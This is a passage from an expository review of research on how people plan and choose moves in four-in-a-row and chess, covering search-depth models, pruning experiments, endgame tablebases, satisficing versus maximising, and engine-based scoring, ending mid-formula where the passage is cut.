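The researchers used settings fitted to games to predict two other kinds of decision. Forty people chose between two moves in prepared positions, and the model predicted 58.6% of their choices, compared with 50% by chance. They also rated their chances of winning, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.38. These are modest successes, although the researchers had deliberately picked positions that were difficult for both the people and the model.

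The researchers also tested whether the model's search matched people's thinking times and eye movements. The size of the tree that the model built for a position helped to predict how long the person had thought, with an average correlation of 0.35. The researchers tracked the eye movements of ten people, and the squares they looked at resembled the squares the model visited, with a correlation of 0.54. People looked more often than chance would predict at squares in the model's best line up to seven plies ahead, though the effect was strongest for the nearest moves. There would be no particular reason for a model that reproduced people's choices through an unrelated process to match where they looked. But people also look at squares to evaluate the current position, so the eye movements are better evidence that people search than that they search to any exact depth.

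### What changes with practice

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. By the last session their playing strength had risen by 90 Elo points, which implies an expected score of about 63% against their first-session selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns, while changes in the evaluation lowered playing strength by about 7. That leaves about 15 points unexplained. The two main contributions each have a standard error of about 11 or 12 points, so there is good evidence that both mattered, but not that overlooking fewer patterns mattered more than planning deeper.

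The table compares this experiment with two others. One limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The other used mobile app records from a sample of 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games. Except for the 90-point gain in the first column, the figures come from multiplying out the researchers' estimated trends.

| | Session 1 to session 5 | 5 seconds to 20 seconds per move | App users, first 20 to last 20 of 100 games |
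|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | +90 Elo | No reliable change | +90 Elo |
| Planning depth | +1.0 ply | +0.6 ply | +0.9 ply |
| Chance of overlooking a pattern | −5 percentage points | +4 percentage points | −2 percentage points |
| Quality of evaluation | Slightly lower | No reliable change | Higher |

People in the five-session experiment moved slightly faster as they improved, so they did not gain depth by thinking longer. The app users did not slow down either.

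With more time per move, people planned more deeply but played no better. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra search. The estimates fit this explanation, but the same fitted model produced the estimates of both depth and omissions. Deeper search makes the simulated player stronger and more omissions make it weaker, so if the fit overstated both for the 20-second games, the simulated player would still have about the right strength. The experiment does support using planning depth as a measure of how much people compute, since depth rose when they had more time.

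The evaluation improved only among the app users, who started with worse weights than the laboratory participants. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the laboratory participants already knew roughly which patterns matter. The game has few patterns to learn, and they expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess or Go, where many useful features are far from obvious.

The best predictor of playing strength may also depend on age. Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues, in *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, fitted the model to 156 players aged 8 to 25. Among those aged 8 to 12, only the quality of the evaluation predicted playing strength. Among those aged 18 to 25, planning depth was the best predictor and evaluation quality did not predict strength. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew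 up, but it suggests that the answer to the dispute between recognition and search may depend on the player.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also reused the memory test. They showed positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had taken part in the five-session experiment and 19 who had never played. In one example, 84% of the experienced players correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row, compared with 42% of the novices. The experienced players made fewer errors overall, which might be because they spent longer rebuilding the boards, but they were more accurate on the patterns that matter in the game even when they took the same amount of time as the novices.

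The researchers propose that players who recognize important patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time and therefore look further ahead. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though it fits the finding that players planned more deeply while moving faster. If it is right, Chase and Simon's memory results are not evidence against deeper search.

### Is it really four to six plies?

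In the fitted models, most people plan four to six plies ahead. That is more than the players reported and more than earlier studies of planning found. It is also more than the two to four steps Mantovani inferred from his experiments.

Part of the difference comes from what the estimated depth measures. The model adds noise to every evaluation, and the noise builds up along a line, so a plan five plies long is fairly definite for the first few moves and vague after that. The stopping rule matters even more. Because the search stops at random, it often continues after one move has become so clearly best that further search can't change the decision, which lengthens the line and raises the estimated depth.

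People are better at deciding when to stop searching than the model's stopping rule. Van Opheusden and colleagues also tried a rule that ends the search once the choice is unlikely to change, and it gave lower estimates of planning depth. They could not tell from the moves alone how unlikely a change had to be before a person stopped, so the moves do not determine a single depth. But stronger players were estimated to plan deeper at every threshold they tried, and under every variant of the model for which they could calculate a planning depth. The finding that practice adds depth is therefore much more secure than the claim that people look four to six plies ahead, which depends on a stopping rule that the researchers consider unrealistic.

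### Branches that people refuse to follow

Unlike alpha-beta pruning, people's pruning can cut off branches that matter. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (*Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, 2012) designed an experiment to find out what makes people abandon a line.

The 46 participants moved among six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move brought a known gain or loss, and participants had to choose a sequence of two to eight moves that earned as much as possible. With eight moves there are 256 sequences. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. The move with the largest gain often came right after the move with the largest loss.

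The researchers compared several models of how people added up the outcomes. In the main one, a person imagining a sequence may stop at any step and ignore the rest. The value of a move is then

immediate outcome + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

where γ is now the probability of stopping at that step. The model allows one probability after a large loss and another after every other outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 50% and 20%. A path that loses 70 and then gains 140 is really worth 70, but this person values it at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0. A path with two gains of 20 is worth 40, and the person values it at 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. They choose the second path and earn 30 less.

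Of the 46 participants, 40 were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than after other outcomes. When the largest loss was 140, this pruning did not lower their totals, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. When the largest loss was 70, pruning lowered their totals considerably, yet people pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues therefore describe pruning as a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort.

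The models explained people's choices better with pruning than without it, even when each outcome could have its own weight. The weights allowed for the possibility that people avoided these sequences because they disliked losses more than they liked equal gains. Participants did treat large losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) found pruning again in 61 new participants, and its best model combined pruning with separate weights for gains and losses. The original experiment had linked more pruning to mild symptoms of depression, but the later one found no difference in pruning between 30 depressed and 31 healthy people.

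Low probabilities can trigger pruning, as large losses do. In a three-step task where some moves had uncertain results, *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that people ignored unlikely outcomes and planned less far ahead.

If chess players have the same reflex, they should be slow to find sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece and gets something better a few moves later. They could miss a four-ply combination that begins with losing a queen but find a six-ply one that begins with a quiet move. The experiments did not involve chess or an opponent, so this remains a prediction. The four-in-a-row model prunes differently, by discarding moves that look much worse than the best one available.

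### What the four-in-a-row model misses

The four-in-a-row model predicts 40.8% of moves, which may mean that it is missing something or that people are that unpredictable. To find out which, some of its developers later trained neural networks, which learn patterns from examples with few built-in assumptions about how people think. The app had supplied 10,874,547 games containing almost 83 million moves. The researchers trained 25 networks of increasing size on 90% of the games, until making them larger no longer improved their predictions. The best network's accuracy is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well any model could predict a player's move from the board alone.

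On games not used for training, the best network predicted 41.7% of the moves and the search model predicted 34.9%. The 34.9% isn't comparable with the earlier 40.8%, because here the model used the same settings for every player. Much of what people do in this game therefore can't be predicted from the board. The search model captures most of the predictable part, but the network learned some regularities that the model lacks.

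By inspecting positions where the two disagreed most, the researchers found three candidates:

- **Opening moves.** Many people start in a corner, especially the top left, for no strategic reason. Adding this habit improved the model a little.
- **Blocking threats.** The model often pursued an attack while the opponent was about to complete four in a row. The blocking move created no pattern of its own, so it scored poorly and the model pruned it before any search could show why it was necessary. People usually blocked. Adding a special weight for immediate threats gave the largest improvement, but it closed only about a tenth of the gap in fit between the model and the network.
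- **Useless patterns.** People sometimes build or block rows that have no room left for a fourth piece. Allowing for this produced no further improvement.

The missed blocks are a problem for interpreting the fitted settings literally. A person may block because the threat catches their eye, while a simulated player finds the same move by search. A model with no setting for noticing threats this way can only explain the block as a result of search. Most of the gap remains unexplained, so estimates of search depth may change as the model improves.

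### Playing a game for the first time

All these people had at least some practice, but Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied players with none in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They invented 121 variations on noughts and crosses, with different boards, winning conditions and numbers of pieces per turn. In one experiment, 302 people played each other at 40 of these games, as well as ordinary noughts and crosses, and nobody played the same game twice.

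The researchers compared three simulated players. The first looked one ply ahead and scored each move by how much it advanced the player's own row and obstructed the opponent's. The second resembled the four-in-a-row model, with a search about five plies deep and a more refined evaluation. The third moved at random. Over 9,892 moves, the one-ply player gave the moves people chose about 1.7 times as much probability as the second player did (geometric mean). It described play best in 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included noughts and crosses, which everyone already knew, and some games in which completing a row loses.

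Researchers also asked 238 people to estimate who was likely to win games they had not played. Their answers closely matched estimates based on about six simulated games in which the one-ply player played itself. The match was worse when the simulated players searched more deeply.

Together with the five-session experiment, this suggests that people begin with a shallow search and deepen it with experience. The comparison between one ply and four to six is imperfect, however, because the deep searcher in the new games differed from the shallow one in its evaluation as well as its depth. The move data therefore do not show how much of its poor fit came from depth alone. The shallow player's advantage also faded towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained and looking ahead was easier. Four to six plies is also probably an overestimate. A first-time player who looks one ply ahead and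 whose evaluation checks whether the opponent is about to win is doing part of what another model would describe as a two-ply search. Collins and colleagues add that their games all belonged to a familiar family, so people may behave differently in games unlike any they know.

### When the search tree is visible

Researchers have to infer people's search from their moves, but some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the lines these models consider with the moves they choose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They ran a tournament among 27 language models and analysed 14 whose full reasoning they could read, such as DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model to convert each piece of reasoning into a search tree, and checked a sample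 against trees that people had drawn up.

The deepest line in a search tree averaged 1.8 plies across the models and 3.5 plies in the model that searched deepest. Models that considered more candidate moves won more games, but searching deeper made no detectable difference after controlling for the number of candidates.

Chen and colleagues then fitted the evaluation from the human study to the language models' moves in two main ways. The full version used minimax to carry values back from the ends of the written lines, while the shallow version evaluated only the position immediately after each candidate move. The shallow version predicted the moves better for every language model they tested. Only the shallow version was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full version on 512. For people, the full version had consistently done better.

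The researchers also edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the passages on the move itself and its immediate consequences cut that to fewer than 5%. Restoring the deeper lines of moves and countermoves as well lowered it by at most about two more percentage points, so those lines had almost no influence on the models' choices.

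Chen and colleagues warn against directly comparing the depths of the language models' and people's search trees, because they read the models' trees from text and inferred the human trees from moves. They tested only one game, and newer language models may behave differently. Their result is also relevant to the older evidence about chess, because de Groot's masters described aloud the lines they considered, and a line they mentioned may have had no effect on the move they played.

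## Solved endgames as a test of how players choose

The search models in the previous section have to estimate how good each position is, but in chess endings with few pieces, a tablebase gives the exact value. Researchers can therefore compare the move a player chose with every other legal move and know which ones are mistakes.

### How programmers build a tablebase

To build a tablebase for a given set of pieces, a program lists every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It then classifies them in rounds, counting in plies:

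1. If the player to move is in checkmate, the position is "mated in 0".
2. If the player to move can reach a "mated in 0" position, the position is "mate in 1".
3. If every legal move leads to a "mate in 1" position, the position is "mated in 2".
4. If the player to move can reach a "mated in 2" position but nothing quicker, the position is "mate in 3", and so on.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is White's turn. White moves the king to c6. Black's king can then go only to b8 or d8, and the queen gives checkmate on b7 or d7. The program works backward from the two checkmates to the positions one ply before them, then to the position in which Black has to choose between b8 and d8. It therefore labels the starting position "mate in 3", counting in plies.

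The program stops after a round in which it classifies no new positions. The remaining positions are draws, because neither player can force checkmate from them. A capture leaves one piece fewer, so programmers have to finish the three-piece tables before the four-piece ones, and so on.

The program never uses a static evaluation, so its results contain no estimation errors. Programmers check for coding mistakes by comparing each entry with the entries for the positions one ply later. The tables leave out castling, which is rarely possible in an ending. A more serious complication is the fifty-move rule, which lets players claim a draw after 50 full moves without a capture or a pawn move. In one seven-piece position that revoof describes, Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture, so the rule would turn the win into a draw. Some tablebases account for the rule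 and others don't, but it rarely matters in the endings people play.

A tablebase's values are exact only for perfect play, so two drawing moves get the same value even if one sets a trap that most opponents would fall into.

### What predicts a blunder

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to compare three possible causes of error: the difficulty of the position, the skill of the player and the time available. They defined a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They took 24.6 million decisions with six or fewer pieces on the board from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play, and 880,000 from international tournaments. They left out lost positions, in which no move can make the result worse.

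Their main measure of difficulty, the blunder potential, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. In the king and pawn ending from the first section, four of White's six moves throw away the win, so the blunder potential is 67%. Real players do much better than random choice, and a simple formula describes how much better. If a player is c times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular blunder, then at blunder potential β the player blunders with probability

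β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players. In positions with a blunder potential of 67%, the rule gives blunder rates of about 12% online and 2% in tournaments. Anderson and colleagues compare the rule to quantal response, since players make every kind of mistake but are more likely to choose better moves.

Blunder potential had a larger effect on how often players blundered than skill or time did. Among online players rated between 1200 and 1800, the weakest blundered less often than the strongest did in positions where the blunder potential was 20 percentage points higher, even though a 600-point rating advantage predicts about 97% of the points in a whole game. Similarly, in games that allowed each player three minutes, players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players with over a minute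 left did in positions where the blunder potential was 20 points higher.

The researchers then trained a program to predict from these facts whether a player had blundered. Half the decisions in their sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information the program used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential only | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
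| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

The full set of difficulty measures also covered how easily the opponent could go wrong on the next ply. This added only two percentage points, and looking further ahead added nothing. The rest of the game tree can still matter to difficulty, but the blunder potential already summarises it, because the tablebase searches the whole tree to decide which moves are blunders.

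Skill mattered more when the researchers compared players in exactly the same position. In 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, the player's rating alone predicted correctly 62% of the time, and the time available to both players did so 54% of the time. Much of difficulty's advantage as a predictor in the full sample therefore comes from how widely positions differ.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples Anderson and colleagues show, the player had a forced win and could not do worse than a draw, so there was no reason to give up the win as part of a longer plan. The researchers do not explain why stronger players did worse. Stronger players may be applying a rule that usually works but fails in these positions.

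Blunder potential reveals little about how hard a position is to understand. If only one move recaptures a queen, the position may have a blunder potential above 90%, yet the player may find the move at once. Two positions may also have the same blunder potential even though one can be won in 5 plies and the other takes 50. To learn how players choose, researchers need a measure of how hard each move is to judge.

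### Two ways to choose among noisy impressions

Salant and Spenkuch (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) start from the idea that complicated moves are harder to judge. In their model, each move has a true value and a level of complexity. The player does not see the true value and forms only an impression of it, represented by a score. The score varies randomly and symmetrically around an average that rises with the true value, and it varies more widely for more complex moves.

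They combine these scores with two ways of choosing:

- **Satisficing.** The player considers the moves one at a time in a random order and plays the first whose score exceeds a threshold, the aspiration level. If none does, the player plays the last one considered.
- **Maximising.** The player considers some or all of the moves, at least two, and plays the one with the highest score.

Unlike Simon's satisficer, the one in this model can be wrong about whether a move is acceptable.

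Suppose a player has three winning moves. Their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the satisficer's threshold is 0. Under either procedure, the player is equally likely to choose each move. Now suppose one move becomes more complex, which raises its standard deviation to 2 and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After, satisficing | After, maximising |
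|---|---|---|---|
| The complex move | 33.3% | 23.6% | 44.5% |
| Each of the other two | 33.3% | 38.2% | 27.7% |

The satisficer would accept each simple move 97.7% of the time but the complex one only 69.1% of the time, because its score now often falls below 0. If the satisficer considers the complex move first, the probability of playing it is therefore 69.1%. If one simple move comes before it, the satisficer must first reject that move, which happens 2.3% of the time. If both come before it, the satisficer must reject both and then plays the complex move by default. Averaging over the three cases gives

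(0.691 + 0.023 × 0.691 + 0.023²) / 3 = 23.6%

The two simple moves share the rest.

A maximiser chooses the move with the highest score, so with three moves to choose from, a wide spread of scores helps a move. The complex move scores above 2 about 31% of the time, compared with 2.3% for each simple move. It also gets very low scores more often, but these hurt its chances less, because a move that doesn't score highest is not chosen, whether it comes second or last. With only two equally good moves, this advantage disappears, and a maximiser would choose each half the time, whatever their spreads.

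Theorem 1 in Salant and Spenkuch generalises the example and does not require a normal distribution. When players satisfice and a move's average score is above the threshold, making the move more complex reduces the chance that they choose it and raises the chance of every other move. If the average is below the threshold, both effects reverse. When players maximise, making a move more complex never raises the chance that they choose another move of equal or higher value, and usually lowers it.

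In chess, the theorem gives a clear test if the average winning move scores above the threshold and the average losing move scores below it. A researcher can compare positions that differ only in how hard one winning move is to judge. When that move is harder to judge, satisficers should choose the other winning moves more often, and maximisers should choose them less often.

### What 227 million choices show

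Salant and Spenkuch measure how hard a move is to judge by the size of the game tree that follows it. Counting every position in that tree would take too long for billions of moves, so they approximate its size with two measures. Depth to mate is the number of plies until checkmate if the winning side forces mate as quickly as possible and the losing side resists as long as possible. Width is the number of legal replies the opponent has.

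The data come from rated games on Lichess between January 2013 and August 2020. They include only positions with six or fewer pieces in which the player had at least one winning move and at least one drawing or losing move. To leave out beginners' learning, they exclude each player's first thousand such decisions. That left about 227 million choices by about 237,000 players, with 4.6 billion legal moves in all. The choices were weighted so that every player counted equally.

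The average position had 20.6 possible moves, of which 15.5 were winning. Players chose a drawing or losing move 6% of the time, about a quarter as often as they would have by choosing at random. Players who made such a move won 31% of the time, compared with 74% for those who chose a winning move.

The mix of winning, drawing and losing moves matters as well as blunder potential. In *Complexity and Choice*, an earlier version of the study, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) estimated that replacing one losing move with a drawing move raises the mistake rate by 0.84 percentage points. This is expected if players judge moves from noisy scores, because a draw is easier than a loss to confuse with a win. Once they accounted for the mix, the number of available moves made practically no difference.

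Salant and Spenkuch then compared choices by the same player across positions with the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves and the same depths for all but one of the winning and losing moves. This comes close to changing the complexity of one move while holding the others fixed. Across all winning moves, depth to mate averaged 25.9 plies with a standard deviation of 17.9. Increasing a winning move's depth by one standard deviation cut the chance that players chose it by 13.9 percentage points, a large drop given that the average chance was 16.7%. Losing moves became slightly more popular as they became more complex, as the model predicts.

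Players were also less likely to choose winning moves with greater width. Salant and Spenkuch state that a one-standard-deviation increase in width lowered the choice rate by 3.9 percentage points, but their estimate of 0.335 points per reply and a standard deviation of 5.0 replies imply a drop of 1.7 points.

These results fit satisficing, but a preference for simple moves could have other causes. Satisficing and maximising differ in what they predict about the other winning moves. The next table shows the change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing another winning move when the depth or width of one winning move increased by one. Maximising predicts negative numbers. These estimates are not directly comparable with the ones above, because they leave out positions with only one winning move.

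| Positions included | One more ply of depth | One more reply |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.50 | +0.54 |
| No drawing moves | +1.52 | +0.81 |
| Without the simplest winning move | +0.32 | +0.41 |
| All winning moves complex | +0.91 | +0.10 |
| Ten or fewer legal moves | +1.64 | +0.16 |
| Long time limits | +1.78 | +0.67 |

All twelve numbers are positive. The depth effect falls by almost four fifths when the simplest winning move is left out, so most of it comes from players picking that move. The remaining effect still has the sign satisficing predicts.

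Salant and Spenkuch repeated the test for each of the 61,337 players who had made at least a thousand of these choices. They could reject maximising at the 5% level for more than 80% of them, so the pattern does not come from a minority of unusual players. In a much smaller set of tournament games, 16 of 20 estimates had the same sign as in the main data and were statistically significant. The other four were too imprecise to determine the sign.

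The 2022 version found large differences between titled and untitled players only in positions where every winning move was complex. Anderson and colleagues had found that a higher rating reduced blunders by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential. Both findings can be true, because a position with few winning moves may still contain an obvious one.

### Checking that complex moves are hard to judge

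The test assumes that depth and width measure how hard a move is to judge. To check this, Salant and Spenkuch recruited 3,966 online chess players in April 2023 and asked each of them to judge moves in 25 positions. The website highlighted one legal move and gave players between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether it was winning, drawing or losing. Winning, drawing and losing moves were equally likely. Each correct answer earned a ticket in a draw for $100 gift cards. The researchers never asked players which move they would choose, so the answers did not depend on whether players satisfice or maximise.

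Players got 37% of the answers wrong. One standard deviation more depth (14.4 plies) was associated with an error rate 9.0 percentage points higher, and one standard deviation more width with a rate 2.0 points higher. The link with depth became stronger when the researchers compared only moves by the same piece in the same position. Depth is thus a good measure of difficulty. Width is a weaker one, and its link with errors almost vanished among participants with Lichess accounts when the researchers made the same comparison and controlled for depth. That group was small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

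### A preference for quick wins

Depth to mate measures how long a win takes as well as how hard it is to see. A maximiser who prefers quick wins would also favour the move with the lower depth, and would choose it more often when the other wins took longer. This would look like satisficing in the data.

To test whether a preference for quick checkmates explains the effect, Salant and Spenkuch look at positions in which every winning move has a depth of at least 50 plies. Players are unlikely to be able to rank such long wins by speed, yet the effect remains. A preference for quick checkmates therefore cannot explain all of it, although players might still recognise some long wins as more straightforward than others.

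Their second answer is that, among winning moves with the same depth to mate, those with greater width (more replies) led to slightly shorter games, because the losing player had more chances to go wrong. A player who wanted to win quickly should therefore favour these moves, but players avoided them. If impatience affects the width estimates, it should make the evidence for satisficing look weaker than it is.

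A narrow move may attract attention because it is a check and not because it is easy to judge, since checks usually leave few replies and many chess players look at them first. The experiment also found little sign that width made moves harder once depth was fixed for Lichess users, the kind of players the main data describe.

A related objection does not depend on impatience. The model assigns every winning move the same value, which is right for a perfect player, but the players in the data won only 74% of games after choosing a winning move. Someone who expects to make mistakes later has good reason to choose the win that is easier to carry out, even after correctly judging that both moves win. The shorter games after wide moves help answer this objection only if they also ended in more wins, since a mistake that gives up the win can also end a game quickly.

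### Players who mark down what they cannot read

The maximiser in the model takes every score at face value. A more careful maximiser would recognise that a high score for a complicated move may be a fluke. Suppose that before examining a move, the player expects it to be worth v₀, and that moves vary around this value with a spread of σ₀. The player then examines the move and gets an impression y, which has a spread of σ. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior beliefs, the player's best estimate is

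v₀ + σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²) × (y − v₀)

The player relies less on noisier impressions. In the three-move example, let a winning move be worth 1 and a drawing move 0, with v₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1. The player then keeps 80% of the impression of a simple move (σ = 0.5) and 20% of the impression of the complex move (σ = 2). The average estimate is 0.8 for each simple move and 0.2 for the complex move, and all three estimates have a spread of 0.4.

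This player is maximising, because they choose the move with the highest estimate. Before one of the three winning moves became complex, they played each 33.3% of the time. Now they play the complex move 5.5% of the time and each of the other two 47.3%. The test would count the increase for the other two as evidence of satisficing.

The result does not depend on these exact numbers. If a player's expectation averages over winning, drawing and losing moves, it must lie between a certain loss and a certain win. Giving less weight to a noisy impression moves the estimate toward that average, which lowers it for a winning move and raises it for a losing one. The higher estimate for losing moves fits the finding that complex losing moves are more popular. The direction can reverse when players read all the moves almost perfectly, because their estimates then move very little toward the average,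 and the wider spread of the complex move's estimate can outweigh that shift.

The theorem excludes players who mark moves down for complexity, because it assumes that a move's average score depends only on its true value. Such players give a lower average score to the more complex of two winning moves. The 2022 version makes the restriction explicit by requiring maximisers' beliefs to rank moves in the same order as their raw impressions. The published version lists Bayesian updating among the ways of judging moves that the model can accommodate, but in its formula for that case, the average score changes with complexity unless the player's expectation equals the move's true value.

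The theorem also assumes that complexity does not affect which moves a maximiser considers. Suppose a maximiser who takes scores at face value overlooks the complex move half the time. They choose each simple move 27.7% of the time when they see the complex move and 50% of the time when they overlook it. The average is 38.9%, almost the same as the satisficer's 38.2%. The theorem likewise assumes that complexity does not affect the order in which satisficers consider moves. If simple moves come to mind first, satisficers will choose them even more often, so the prediction for satisficers still holds, whereas overlooking complex moves can reverse the prediction for maximisers.

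Outside chess, there is evidence that people mark down options they find complex. *Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,245 people. In one, participants used evidence to work out how likely each of two outcomes was, then priced a bet on each outcome that paid $30 if it occurred. One of the outcomes must have a probability of at least 50%, so at least one of the bets should be worth as much as a 50–50 chance of $30. Participants valued the bets at $12.70 on average and the 50–50 chance at $14.30. The gap disappeared when they did a task with the same arithmetic in a simpler form.

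The people in these experiments were cautious in a way that Bayes' rule does not explain. A cautious chess player would also mark down complex losing moves, which by itself would make those moves less popular, but Salant and Spenkuch found them slightly more popular. Caution could still explain the choices among winning moves if noise explained the choices among losing moves. The experiments did not involve a game, so they show that marking down is common, but not that chess players do it.

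Rejecting maximising for over 80% of players therefore rules out only maximisers who treat noisy scores as accurate and whose attention does not depend on complexity. Stopping at the first good-looking move remains a natural explanation, especially when so many moves win, but the choices alone do not distinguish it from other explanations.

People's judgments of moves could help separate the explanations. Suppose players call a move winning if its score is above 0.5, losing if it is below −0.5, and drawing otherwise. The next table shows how they would classify the complex winning move in the example.

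| Answer | Scores taken at face value | Noisy scores marked down |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 60% | 23% |
| Drawing | 17% | 73% |
| Losing | 23% | 4% |

Players should often mistake hard wins for losses if the first account is right, but nearly always for draws if the second is. In analyzing the experiment, Salant and Spenkuch count both answers as errors, and both accounts predict more errors for complex moves.

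## Scoring moves with an engine when the true value is unknown

When too many pieces remain for a tablebase, researchers score moves with an engine that plays far better than the people in the study. They then measure how far a move's score falls below that of the best move the engine found.

### One move, two scores

Strittmatter and colleagues give an example from their data on professional games. If Black had moved a knight to b4, the engine would have put White ahead by 0.95 pawn units. Black captured on b2 with the queen instead, and the engine put White ahead by 1.14.

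- **Agreement with the engine** is 0 for this move. It would have been 1 for the knight move, or for any other move with the same score. Averaged over many moves, it gives the share on which the player matched the engine.
- **Loss in pawn units** is 1.14 − 0.95 = 0.19. It would have been 0 for the knight move.

Agreement with the engine and average loss can rank players differently. Suppose one player matches the engine on 20 of 40 moves and loses 0.19 pawn units on each of the other 20. Agreement is 50% and the average loss is 0.095. Another player matches the engine on 39 of 40 moves and gives away a queen, worth 9 pawn units, on the remaining move. Agreement is 97.5%, but the average loss is 0.225.

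Agreement with an engine also depends on the positions a player gets. Almost everyone finds a forced recapture, so a game full of exchanges produces high agreement at any level of play. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) lists this dependence among the known pitfalls of relying on agreement alone, along with selection effects and multiple testing. Someone who searches a player's games for the best match with an engine will usually find one with high agreement.

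### What a lost pawn costs

Lichess points out that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in a level position but makes almost no difference in a game that is already won or lost. The site therefore converts engine scores into winning chances before it labels a move a mistake. The forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes the formula, which simplifies to this for a player who is ahead by c centipawns:

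winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

In the example, Black's chance falls from about 41% to 40%.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) dealt with the same problem by shrinking losses that occur far from equality. On its scale, a drop from a lead of *a* pawn units to a lead of *b* counts as ln((1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*)), and the same rule applies in reverse to a player who falls further behind. Black's loss of 0.19 becomes ln(2.14 / 1.95) = 0.093. The table shows the loss of exactly one pawn unit on both scales.

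| Player's score before and after | Winning chance before and after | Loss on Regan and Haworth's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | 50% to 41% | 0.69 |
| +3 to +2 | 75% to 68% | 0.29 |
| +6 to +5 | 90% to 86% | 0.15 |
| +10 to +9 | 98% to 96% | 0.10 |

The S-shaped curve behind the Lichess formula has good support. Regan reports in *Depth of Satisficing* that the average result of real games, plotted against the engine's score, fits a curve of this type almost perfectly. The curve flattens only a little for weaker players, but it shifts a long way when one player has a much higher rating than the other. The player to move also scores 2 to 3 percentage points less than the opponent would with the same engine score. Games between computers show no such gap, and Regan's explanation is that the player to move has the first chance to blunder.

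The steepness of the curve is less settled. According to the forum post, Stockfish's documentation equates a lead of one pawn unit with a 50% chance of winning, nearly a 50% chance of drawing and hardly any chance of losing. That is an expected score of about 75%, while the Lichess formula gives 59%. The poster suspected that both pages were out of date with newer versions of Stockfish.

Conversion can also hide how being ahead or behind changes the way people play. Regan and Haworth chose their scale because it made the average loss roughly equal at every size of advantage in over 150,000 games. They expected players who were ahead to care less about small differences and players who were behind to take risks. If players who are ahead do become careless, a scale chosen this way will remove part of the evidence for it.

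### Which moves count, and which engine scores them

Players memorise openings, so scoring their first moves may measure memory rather than choices made at the board. Researchers therefore drop the opening. Regan and Haworth skip the first 8 moves, and Strittmatter and colleagues skip the first 15. Professionals sometimes prepare further than that, so some memorised moves probably remain. Regan and Haworth also drop repeated positions and those where one side leads by more than three pawn units.

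The choice of engine matters more. In *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the engine was Stockfish 16 with a 15-ply search. Other studies have used much weaker ones:

| Study | Engine | Depth in plies | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regan and Haworth | Rybka 3 | 13 | 2650 to 2700 |
| Strittmatter and colleagues | Stockfish 8 | 21 | About 3150 |
| Bilalić and colleagues | Stockfish 16 | 15 | Over 3550, probably without the depth limit |

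The number of plies an engine searches is a poor guide to its strength, because programs differ in how many lines they cut short or extend. Regan and Haworth mention rumours that Rybka understated its depth. They estimated that their engine played at about the level of the best players they studied, so a player rated 2700 may sometimes have been right to disagree with it.

Much stronger engines have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023) found that 0.7% of the moves in their data scored better than the move Stockfish had recommended. An engine that scores the position after a move starts its search one ply further on, so it may find something the earlier search missed. The researchers counted these better-scoring moves as having no error.

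### A rating from the moves alone

An Elo rating depends on results, and a game yields only one result. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, argues for judging a player's individual decisions instead, partly because there are many more of them. A professional who plays 50 games a year, each with about 30 moves after the opening, makes about 1,500 decisions that an engine can score.

Regan and Haworth's method starts from the scores of all the reasonable moves in a position, not just the best one and the one played. If five moves are nearly equal and the rest are far worse, even an excellent player should choose each of the five about 20% of the time. If one move is clearly better than the rest, most players should find it.

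Let δ be the scaled loss from a move. The model first computes

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

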